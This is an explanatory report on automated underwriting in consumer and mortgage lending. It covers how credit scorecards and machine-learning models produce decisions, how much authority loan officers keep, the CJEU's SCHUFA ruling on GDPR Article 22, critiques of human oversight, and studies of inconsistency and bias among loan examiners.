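# Automated underwriting in lending: who decides, what happens to staff judgement, and how refusals are explained

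## What is automated underwriting, and how does a loan application pass through it?

Underwriting means judging whether to lend to an applicant, how much and on what terms. An automated underwriting system is software that takes an applicant's data and returns an approval, a refusal or a referral to a person, often with an interest rate and a credit limit. Banks, credit unions, mortgage companies and online lenders use these systems for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and mortgages, and increasingly for business loans. Most use credit scoring, a statistical method of estimating, as a number, the risk that a borrower will not repay. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) linked scoring to large savings in cost and time, which most observers believed had widened access to credit.

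The systems also changed the work of loan officers, the employees who deal with applicants. Loan officers once interviewed the customer, formed a view, and either made the decision or argued for it. At many lenders they now enter data and pass on a result. Some have discretion, meaning the authority to depart from the result in a particular case. Others have none, and may be unable to find out how the system reached the result.

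### From the form to the answer

Lenders do not all follow the same order, but a personal loan application usually begins when a loan officer in a branch, or the applicant on a phone, types in a name and address, income, employment, existing debts, and the amount and purpose of the loan. The software compares these details with outside records to check that the applicant exists and is the person named on the form, and it looks for signs of fraud. Upstart, an American company whose software underwrites loans for banks and credit unions, uses machine-learning models at this stage too. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists models that verify income and identity and models that detect loan stacking, the practice of taking several loans at once from different lenders.

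Next the system requests a file from a credit bureau, a company that gathers records of what people have borrowed and how they have repaid it. The three national bureaus in the United States collect their data independently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores* explains, so their files on the same person may differ. Some scoring models use only the bureau file, while others also use income and employment history from the application form. US law prohibits scoring systems from using race, sex, marital status, national origin or religion.

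The system then applies the lender's policy rules, which are fixed grounds for refusal such as an applicant below the legal age, a current bankruptcy, or a requested sum above the product's maximum. The software compares a value with a limit, without predicting anything about the individual, and refuses any applicant who fails the check, however good the rest of the file looks.

An applicant who clears the policy rules gets a score. The simplest tool for producing one is a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. An invented scorecard with three factors shows the arithmetic:

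| Factor | Most points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit limits | 120 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 60 |
| Recent payment record | 150 | 130 |
| Total | 360 | 235 |

This applicant has paid nearly every bill on time but has drawn heavily on existing credit cards, which is why the first row brings in so little. The lender has set a cut-off of 250, the score below which an application is refused or referred. At 235 the applicant falls 15 points short, and the system returns a refusal. (Lenders also work out the reasons they state for a refusal from these same columns.)

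For applicants above the cut-off, the score usually also affects the price of the loan. Lenders multiply the probability of default by the share of the loan they expect to lose if the borrower defaults. With a 4% probability and a 60% loss, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.60, or 2.4% of the loan, and the interest has to cover that along with the lender's funding and running costs. An applicant who scores 255 may therefore pay much more than one who scores 340, although both are above the cut-off. Upstart prices loans to a target return, which it calculates from estimated cash flows that allow for credit losses and early repayment.

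The price and the cut-off depend on both the applicant's file and how much risk the lender's managers choose to carry. Managers can change that choice when the economy changes, so a person who applies twice in a year with identical finances could get two different answers. Upstart gives its lending partners an index of how much current economic conditions add to the risk of default. In June 2026 the index was about 1.5 against a baseline of 1.0, which means roughly 50% more risk than in baseline conditions.

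The last step is the system's output, such as an approval or a referral. An approval may still depend on payslips or other documents. A referral sends the file to an underwriter, an employee who judges applications and often never meets the customer. Applications are typically referred because the score is close to the cut-off, details do not match, or the credit bureau file contains too little information to score.

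### Where the points come from

The points on a real scorecard come from the records of past borrowers. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and described each step. The modeller first defines default, the event the score is meant to predict. In this dataset, default means a payment more than 90 days late.

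The modeller then divides each factor into bands and counts the defaults in each. Among borrowers with a monthly income of 9,900 or more, 4.4% defaulted; among those between 2,692 and 4,000, 9.1% did. Each band gets a value known as its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln (share of all repayers who fall in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in the band)

The top income band held 13.7% of the repayers and 8.7% of the defaulters. The ratio of these shares is about 1.56, and its natural logarithm is 0.45. The logarithm is positive when a band holds a larger share of the repayers than of the defaulters, and negative when it holds a smaller share.

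A logistic regression combines the factors. This is a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is the applicant's weight of evidence on one factor, and the fitting procedure finds the weights w and the constant b that best match what past borrowers did. Finally, the modeller converts the result into whole points. Poretschkin and Naeven chose a scale on which every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. In their scorecard, a borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one who has been late once loses 13, and one who has been late twice or more loses 29. The gap between the best and worst records is 37 points, which multiplies the odds of repayment by 2^(37/20), or about 3.6. Each score therefore corresponds to a probability of default, and the lender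 sets the cut-off at the lowest odds of repayment it will accept.

Building a scorecard takes a fair amount of human judgement. Poretschkin and Naeven dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. They also required risk to move in one direction across the bands of a factor, with limited exceptions. A first, mechanical split of income broke that requirement because the poorest band defaulted slightly less often than the one above it. A modeller who finds such a reversal redraws the bands or discards the factor. An algorithm drew the bands and picked the factors for one scorecard, and the researchers did both by hand for the other. The two performed almost identically, with a 0.852 and 0.850 chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. People exercise their judgement once, when they build the scorecard, and it then applies to every future applicant without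 their considering any particular one.

### What a machine-learning model does differently

A machine-learning model for lending normally predicts the probability of default, as a scorecard does, but it combines the factors differently. On the invented scorecard, a given level of card use earns 45 points whether the applicant has held credit for one year or thirty. A decision tree, a common building block of machine-learning models, works through a branching series of questions, so card use may affect the prediction only for people with short credit histories. Statisticians call this an interaction between factors. Lenders' models often combine hundreds of trees, and in such a model the effect of heavy card use depends on everything else in the file, so it has no fixed number of points.

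Automated underwriting can also use more inputs than traditional scoring. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the small set of variables in traditional scoring, such as income, employment history and repayment records, with models that draw on transactions, behaviour and digital traces and may rely on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. The wider data can help people with no local credit history, such as recent immigrants, because a traditional scorecard has little information about them. This complexity also makes it hard to reconstruct why an applicant received a particular score.

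Lenders retrain these models from time to time on newer loans, because the patterns in the data change over time. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, reported that banks do not let models keep learning on their own after deployment. The model therefore stays the same from one applicant to the next until staff install a new version.

More complex models have been somewhat more accurate than older ones in published comparisons. A much-cited 2015 benchmark compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), the benchmark found that ensembles, which pool many models, beat the older methods by 3 to 5 points on the ranking measure described above, where 50 is a coin toss and 100 is perfect. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026)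 reviews an earlier comparison at credit unions, which found modest but systematic gains from neural networks. A few points can be worth a lot of money on a large loan book, but logistic regression, the older method, remains the default in regulated retail lending. A customer refused by a bank in 2026 may well have been scored with a points table of a kind that lenders were already using in the 1990s.

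### What employees may do with the output

Staff can have more or less say in lending decisions whichever model the lender uses. A lender can let employees overrule a neural network but not a scorecard. Three arrangements are common, and the applicant with 235 points fares differently in each.

Under decision support, the system makes a recommendation, but an employee may decide otherwise. A loan officer or underwriter who sees the score and the recommendation to refuse reads the rest of the file, perhaps learns that the card balances came from a single emergency, and can still approve the loan, which is called an override. ECB Banking Supervision found that European banks using AI for credit scoring normally use it as decision support, though they sometimes automate small retail loans. Banks tend to keep people involved in business lending too. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who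 Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks where AI tools score the company and draft the loan memo before the request goes to a group of bankers.

Other lenders let the system settle the clear cases and refer the borderline ones to an underwriter. If the lender in the example referred every score from 230 to 270, an underwriter would review the applicant with 235. The system would refuse an applicant with 180 and approve one with 320 without an employee looking at either file. The remaining underwriters see applicants with mismatched addresses, irregular incomes or borderline scores, and they spend their time on documents and follow-up questions. Loan officers gather the papers that the underwriters ask for. According to Cometa's *Fintech and Traditional Banks*, traditional banks build human oversight into their credit committees and take days or weeks to decide, while financial technology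 firms answer in minutes and often limit oversight to escalated cases.

Employees cannot influence, adapt or overrule the decision of a substitutive system, so a score of 235 means a refusal, and the loan officer tells the customer. Loan officers still advise on products, help with the form, chase missing documents and deal with the customer's reaction, but they no longer have any authority over the decision. That authority now belongs to the analysts who build the model and the managers who set the policy rules and the cut-off.

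One bank can use all three arrangements at the same time, with a substitutive system for small online loans, referral for car loans and decision support for large business credit.

### How lenders got here

The statistical approach dates from 1941, when the economist David Durand applied discriminant analysis, a technique for separating two groups, to instalment loans. From the late 1950s the Californian firm Fair, Isaac and Company built scorecards for lenders, and by the 1990s logistic regression had become the industry's standard method.

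Automated underwriting spread to mortgages in 1995, when Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from American lenders, released Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. A lender submitted a file and learned within minutes whether the loan met the buyer's standards or needed a human underwriter. The company buying the loan set the rules, so the lender's own management could not change them. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, recalls that a Federal Reserve governor spoke in 1997 about the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting.

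Machine learning entered credit scoring as an alternative to logistic regression. Influential results on US consumer loans appeared in 2010, followed by a large benchmark study in 2015. Banks were slower to adopt it. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, increased strongly between 2023 and 2024.

By 2026 lenders were also using agents, language-model programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that review documents, assess risk and write to borrowers. One product, from the software company Tavant, lets an estate agent request a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and amount with a single typed instruction. Tavant reports a 33% cut in the time a refinancing application takes, but this does not show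 how often an agent, rather than a scoring model behind it, determines who gets a loan. Barr said in late 2025 that large institutions were still exploring agents for their financial models, and that decisions from such models must be explainable and replicable, standards that developers were struggling to meet.

### How many decisions are fully automated

The clearest recent figure comes from Upstart, which reports that 91% of loans on its American marketplace were fully automated in the first half of 2026, down one percentage point from a year earlier. For personal loans, "fully automated" means that no Upstart employee had to act between the customer's request for a rate and the payout of the loan.

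The figure covers only loans that were made, so it leaves out refusals, the decisions customers are most likely to question. Only about 19% of rate requests in that period ended in a loan, and the rest include both people the system turned down and people who did not take up an offer. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, Upstart measures automation only up to approval, because local requirements can require a person to act before the money is paid out. Automation also varies greatly by type of loan. On the *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that just over a quarter of its home loans were fully automated.

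The 91% figure also excludes work by anyone outside Upstart. Partner banks have been the lenders of record, and a bank employee's review of a file would not be counted. That gap may shrink, because Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that the company intends its own national bank to become the primary originator of the loans. The software and the legal responsibility for lending would then sit within the same company.

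## When has the system, and not the employee, made the decision?

Upstart's count of loans that no employee touched doesn't show how much employees contributed to the others. A loan carries an employee's name whether the underwriter read the file closely and changed the answer, or just saw that the payslips were there and clicked the option the software had highlighted.

Formal authority is the right to make a decision official. Whoever holds it signs the approval or refusal and answers for it later. Effective authority lies with the people whose judgement settles the outcome. According to *Module 2*, a training text on mortgage underwriting in the United States, only the underwriter can make a credit decision, and the software makes a recommendation. This correctly describes who signs, but it would also be true of an underwriter who had followed every recommendation for ten years, so it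 does not show who has effective authority.

One way to tell whether the system or the employee made a decision is to change one input at a time. If the loan officer learns something reassuring about the applicant who scored 235 against a cut-off of 250, and the bank still refuses the loan because the score hasn't changed, the officer's judgement did not affect the decision. If the officer's opinion stays the same but a score of 260 would turn the refusal into an approval, the outcome depended on the score. "The system decided" is shorthand, because effective authority in such a case lies with the people who built the model and chose the cut-off.

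The system's output can become the decision in four ways. The lender may give staff no power to override it, or may give them that power but discourage them from using it. The lender may follow a score that it buys from another firm. Or the company that will buy the loan may favour loans that its own software has approved, which puts much of the effective authority outside the lender.

### Staff who cannot overrule the system, and staff who rarely do

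The system has clearly made the decision when it replaces the employee's judgement, as with the substitutive system a German bank introduced for its loan consultants. Most of the difficult cases are at banks where staff have some say, because their formal authority can be much greater than their actual influence on decisions.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study for the computing conference FAccT, examines who has a say in German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups, then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, representatives of the credit bureau SCHUFA and officials from BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers used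 the transcripts to model the lending process and look for what affects people's contribution to it.

The interviewees described bank software that gives loan applications a traffic-light colour. It combines the credit bureau's score with the bank's own data on income, spending and account history, and applies if-then rules that management has chosen. Green means the front-desk employee should generally approve the loan, and red means refusal. Yellow means the rules give no clear answer, and the file goes to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

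HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an account of the same project from the team's Berlin institute, describes the front desk more bluntly. Employees there can see the scores but have no authority to decide when the data are clear, except in unusual cases that need an individual solution. On an ordinary application, then, a person has effective authority only when the result is yellow. How often that happens matters a great deal, but the researchers did not count it.

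Züger and colleagues collected examples of staff changing an outcome. One adviser described a couple in which the husband had taken severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the money easily covered the gap, but the system registered him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave got a home loan because a colleague agreed to process everything by hand. Züger and colleagues call this special-case handling, and they add it to a list of nine roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors had drawn up for people in automated processes. Front-desk staff usually fill another role on that list, the interface role, in which they help customers enter their details correctly.

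Discretion also worked against applicants. The same adviser had heard colleagues in the credit department turn down a business customer because another firm in that sector had once defaulted. And an unusual case gets special handling only if somebody notices it. A banking expert pointed out that online forms have no free-text field, so an applicant with severance pay in the bank may have nowhere to mention it.

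The study sorts the influences on staff into those that concern the employees themselves, those that concern the technology, and external ones such as law and a shortage of skilled workers. Several directly affect what an employee risks by overriding the system. An employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts will be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the volume of loans. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Overriding a refusal is also riskier for the employee than upholding it. If the borrower defaults, the employee is held responsible for the bad loan, whereas a good customer whom the bank wrongly refused goes elsewhere.

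How well employees understand the software also matters. Some who used these rule-based systems every day called them AI, while managers explained that they contained no machine learning. An employee who overestimates the software has less reason to question it.

"But people make the decisions," one credit-risk expert told the researchers, and many others agreed. They may be right about the cases they remember. But the study relies on professionals' accounts of their own work, and an unusual file that someone rescued is easier to recall than the many that went through on green or red. The interviews show that staff have ways to change an outcome and reasons not to use them, but not how often staff use them.

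### Loans that someone else will buy

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still assess the mortgages they buy with their own software. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector is now Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae's is still Desktop Underwriter, and Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the rulebook for lenders that sell to the company, lists four recommendations it can return:

| Recommendation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan fits Fannie Mae's terms |
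| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but some feature of the loan, such as its size, falls outside those terms |
| Refer with Caution | The risk is too high for Fannie Mae to take the loan on the software's assessment |
| Out of Scope | The software cannot assess this kind of loan or borrower |

A Refer with Caution result from Desktop Underwriter restricts how the lender can deliver a loan, so it is more than a request for a second opinion. According to an earlier version of the rule, Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2015), these loans carry a greater risk of serious delinquency than approved ones. If the data were accurate, the lender cannot deliver the loan as one that Desktop Underwriter has assessed.

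Manual underwriting lets a person judge the application, but only within the rules of the loan's buyer. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, an underwriter who finds a material error in the credit data should have the credit bureau correct it and then resubmit the file. If there is no time for that, or if extenuating circumstances explain the borrower's bad record, the lender may underwrite the loan by hand, as long as Fannie Mae accepts manual underwriting for that type of loan. The loan must still meet Fannie Mae's standard guidelines, and the lender must mark it with a special code on delivery.

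Freddie Mac's software rates loans as Accept or Caution. According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, a guide from the mortgage site Homebuyer, an Accept gives the lender some relief from liability, while a Caution requires a full manual review, a written assessment of the risk, and strengths in the file that offset its weaknesses. The relief is valuable because a lender that sells a mortgage promises that the loan meets the buyer's standards, and may have to buy it back if it does not.

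Automated underwriting software takes away much more of an underwriter's power to approve loans than of the power to refuse them. Underwriters keep their formal authority, but using it to approve a loan against the software's recommendation takes more hours and leaves the lender with more risk. If the lender cannot sell the loan, it could keep it on its own books, but many mortgage companies don't have the money to do this and can hardly make loans that they cannot sell. Refusing is easier because an Approve from the software does not oblige anyone to lend, and an underwriter who sees something troubling in the papers can still turn the applicant down.

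### Scores that another firm calculates

European law has had to settle who decides when the lender and the scorer are different companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and where the person has explicitly consented. (Rights to an explanation and to human review attach to such decisions.)

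Article 22 of the GDPR plainly covers a lender whose software refuses online applications with nobody involved, and the regulation's preamble uses that example. The harder case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost in 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That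 court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence affects the applicant significantly, so the CJEU held that calculating it was itself the decision.

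The judges also had a practical reason for treating SCHUFA's score as the decision. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the applicant could demand information about the logic involved only from the bank, which generally does not have it. SCHUFA has that information but would not have to give it to her, because it would not have made a decision. The ruling closes this gap by placing the duties on the firm whose calculation determines the outcome. In the terms used here, the bank held the formal authority, but the CJEU found that the credit bureau held the effective authority.

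The judgment sets no percentage for how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observed that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice. That description is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because people with low scores often have missed payments and heavy debts that the bank can see for itself. A bank that ignored the score might refuse most of them anyway. A better test would compare applicants whose files look alike to the bank but whose scores differ. If their outcomes differ sharply, the bank is relying on the score. The ruling also implies that one bureau's score could be a decision for a bank that nearly always follows it and only information for a bank that gives it little weight.

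Züger and colleagues take the ruling to cover a bank employee who accepts a recommendation without considering it. That goes somewhat beyond the case, which concerned a score from outside the bank, and the judges did not examine how the bank's own staff had handled the application. Regulators' guidance supports the wider view more directly. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, has advised that having a person rubber-stamp a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

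The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which, according to the law firm Michalsons, had to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring. The court had already expressed doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

Article 22 may also change. The CJEU described it as a prohibition, which binds companies whether or not the person concerned invokes it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the amendments would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A negotiating paper from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but clarifies that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made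 it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, when the European Parliament had not settled its own. Until the member states and the Parliament agree, the existing article applies.

### The case against relying on a human check

Companies can avoid a law that restricts "solely" automated decisions by adding a person to the process. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, from statutes to manuals for risk-assessment software. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful".

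Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing automated advice. They tend to defer to it even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias, and training reduces this bias but does not remove it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When people do override the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explanations did not reliably help, and in some experiments they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green sees a deeper problem behind these results. An organisation buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than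 making the prediction themselves.

His second objection, which builds on this, is that the human check legitimises a system that hardly anyone is checking. When critics warn that an algorithm makes errors, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision, and the warning loses its force. The agency then uses the algorithm, and the person catches few of the errors. When one of them does harm, the agency can blame the employee. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users.

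Green wrote about governments, but he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and it is not hard to apply to a bank branch. A loan officer who cannot see how the score was calculated signs the refusal and takes the complaint, while the bank can tell a regulator that a human decided.

The best reply to Green is that most of his evidence is sound but may not describe good lending staff. In much of the research he cites, people are asked to second-guess a prediction, whereas the adviser with the retiring customer knew a fact that the system had no field for. A risk analyst looking at a yellow result has no clear recommendation to defer to. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also accepts that it is an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight,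 and mentions promising results from asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

This reply works for yellow lights and for special cases that reach an employee who is willing to listen. It works much less well for an ordinary red light on an online application, where nobody is looking for the missing fact. It also doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, which holds wherever a regulator accepts a signature as proof of judgement. Green wants an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before it uses an algorithm. He does not want to abandon human oversight, so someone who believes in the skill of loan officers could accept this demand without giving up that belief.

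### What a 2% override rate can mean

The figure a lender can most easily produce is its override rate, the share of the system's outputs that employees reverse. Some regulators' guidance points the same way. As Green reports, European and British data protection authorities have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated. Suppose, then, that a bank reports a rate of 2%. Three separate quantities produce that number:

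override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs that staff reverse, and f is the share of correct outputs that staff reverse. One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so banks with very different values of e, h and f can have the same 2% reversal rate. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
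|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 25 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that staff reverse | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| Right outputs that staff reverse | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 9 | 180 | 212 |

Bank A has a good system and attentive employees. At Bank B, every override is justified, but staff let nine in ten of the system's errors through. Staff at Bank C are as likely to reverse a correct output as a wrong one, and the bank makes more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone.

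A higher override rate would not by itself show that employees make the decisions. Green argues that an organisation should improve or stop using a system that needs constant correction. A target for overrides would also encourage staff to reverse decisions just to meet it.

The override rate also depends on what the bank counts. If a bank's system rates applications green, yellow or red, an analyst who decides a yellow case is not overriding anything, because the system gave no clear recommendation. Such a bank could send 15% of its applications to analysts, never reverse a green or red rating, and report an override rate of zero.

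To find out whether employees are checking, a bank could mix test files in with the real ones, some with errors such as another person's bankruptcy or an income missing a digit. It could then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound files they wrongly reverse. This measures h and f directly, at least for errors of the planted kind. A bank could also give two groups of underwriters the same test files with different recommendations attached. If the decisions change with the recommendation and little else, the system has made the decision. Time spent on each file and the documents that staff opened are weaker evidence, though a bank would struggle to show that an employee reviewed an application refused in four seconds.

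The share of wrong outputs, e, is the hardest to measure. A lender eventually learns which approved borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and bearing the losses on those who default.

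## Why do lenders want the same rules applied to every applicant?

A system's wrong refusals are hard to count, but a lender can easily discover that two of its employees decide the same application differently. Suppose two loan officers in one branch see the same scores and both have discretion. If one in effect requires 240 points and the other 260, whether an applicant with 250 gets the loan depends on which officer is on duty.

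Inconsistent decisions are unfair to applicants, since similar cases should get similar answers, and they also lose the bank money. Suppose a branch's standard averages 250, but a lenient officer approves people with 245 while a strict one refuses people with 255. On the scale that Poretschkin and Naeven used, where every 20 points double the odds of repayment, the refused applicant's odds are about 1.4 times those of the approved one. If both officers see similar customers, a single cut-off of 250 would give the bank about as many loans and fewer defaults, without any improvement in the score itself.

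Lenders also want a fixed rule because employees who cannot make exceptions cannot favour a friend or act on a prejudice. A computer can apply the rule in seconds. An auditor can rerun last year's applications and check that each got the answer the rule prescribes, which nobody can do with an officer's impression of a customer. An analyst can test a new rule on old applications before it affects anyone. Even a bad rule has these advantages, but whether it leads to fewer defaults than the officers' decisions did depends on how well it predicts repayment.

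Most of these reasons applied at the German bank whose loan consultants no longer have a say in loan decisions. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, call it Main Finance, a pseudonym. The bank had high default rates on small loans, which it blamed on its consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. It was losing customers to online banks that took days while it took weeks, and it had too few qualified consultants and too many front-desk staff. The automated system handles loans of up to about $100,000. Customers can get an answer within minutes and the money the same day, and former front-desk staff can take applications. Defaults fell and profits rose after the bank introduced the system, though better data or a change in the customers may explain part of this.

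Strich and colleagues illustrate how the work changed with a hypothetical consultant, Sarah, who has known her customer Tim for years. Before automation, she lends him $80,000 although his account is sometimes overdrawn and he still owes money to another bank. The automated system refuses him because he has too much debt. Sarah may have been doing a friend a favour, or she may have known something relevant about Tim. The file would look the same in both cases, so it is hard for managers to trust consultants' discretion even when they use it well.

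### How much loan officers differ

A British lender that assigns customers to staff by rotation provides good evidence that loan decisions vary with the person making them. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) studied 254 of the firm's loan examiners. Its loans averaged just under £300, at interest rates of about 600% a year. A customer who walked into a branch went to the next examiner in line, except that immigrants went only to examiners with the same ethnic background. The examiner looked at the credit record, asked some questions and decided on the spot. Because chance determined which examiner a customer met, the examiners in a branch saw similar customers, and lasting differences in their approval rates came from the examiners themselves.

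Of 45,507 first-time applicants, 66% took out a loan. Moving from the strictest examiner to the most lenient raised that chance by 36 percentage points. This gap exaggerates the usual difference between examiners, partly because a typical examiner had seen only 179 applicants in a given branch and could have had a run of good or bad ones. The standard deviation across examiners was 4.7 points, so about nine in every hundred applicants would get a loan from an examiner one standard deviation more lenient than average but not from one who was one standard deviation stricter.

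The examiners also held some groups to a higher standard. Dobbie and colleagues looked at marginal borrowers, who got a loan from a lenient examiner but would have been refused by a strict one. If examiners applied one standard to everyone, marginal borrowers from different groups should be about equally profitable. Marginal immigrants earned the lender nearly four times as much as marginal native-born borrowers, a difference of £566, and older marginal borrowers earned it £348 more than younger ones. Profits from marginal men and women did not differ.

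Prejudice does not seem to have been the cause. The examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans and fell with defaults in the first few months, whereas the lender made most of its money from customers who kept borrowing for a year or two. Judged by early default, the examiners treated immigrants and older people like everyone else. They were following a fairly consistent rule that aimed at the wrong target, and a system trained to predict early default would probably have refused the same people. In a simulation, a machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit earned over 30% more per applicant and removed the bias. (At 600% interest, what is profitable for the lender may not be good for the borrower.)

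### The car-loan experiment

A large American car lender tested an automated underwriting system, launched in 2013, against its human underwriters by sending each application at random to one or the other with equal probability. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the profitability of the underwriters' loans at 26.4%, and these differences at 2.7 percentage points for profitability and 1.6 points for the default rate. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to some 140,000 loans.

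The system also charged more. Its interest rates averaged 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers paid for part of the extra profit.

Human and automated underwriting differed most where underwriters had a reason to stretch the rules. When a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. The lender also competed with others for each loan, and underwriters could make a risky borrower a more attractive offer by keeping the loan just below that limit. Among loans just below 125%, those underwritten by people went to riskier borrowers at lower rates than the system's loans did, which defeated the limit's purpose. After three years, the system's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the underwriters' loans.

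In this experiment, human underwriters matched the system on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex ones, such as loans to borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts, although people might be expected to do best on difficult files. However, Jansen and colleagues defined complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting default, and a loan can be hard to predict even if its file contains nothing that a person could usefully interpret. The lender also bought its loans from dealerships, so its underwriters probably had less contact with customers than Sarah had with Tim.

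The experiment does not isolate the effect of consistency, because the system also used different prices and criteria from the underwriters and had no incentive to win deals. An older study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009), bears more directly on uniformity. It examined a car finance company that adopted credit scoring and found a gain of roughly $1,000 per loan. About half came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering safer borrowers larger or easier loans. According to the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, scoring also narrowed the differences in profit between dealerships, apparently by replacing local knowledge that had been good at some dealerships and poor at others.

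### Mortgages: prejudice, risk and effort

A loan officer can treat people unequally before any scoring rule applies, and a uniform cut-off does not help people who never reach the scoring stage. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues, in *Discrimination In Mortgage Lending*, e-mailed American mortgage loan officers while posing as prospective borrowers of different races, and found that a net 1.8% of the officers discriminated by not replying. Frame, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, matched nearly all US mortgage applications to individual officers and found that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application with a minority officer.

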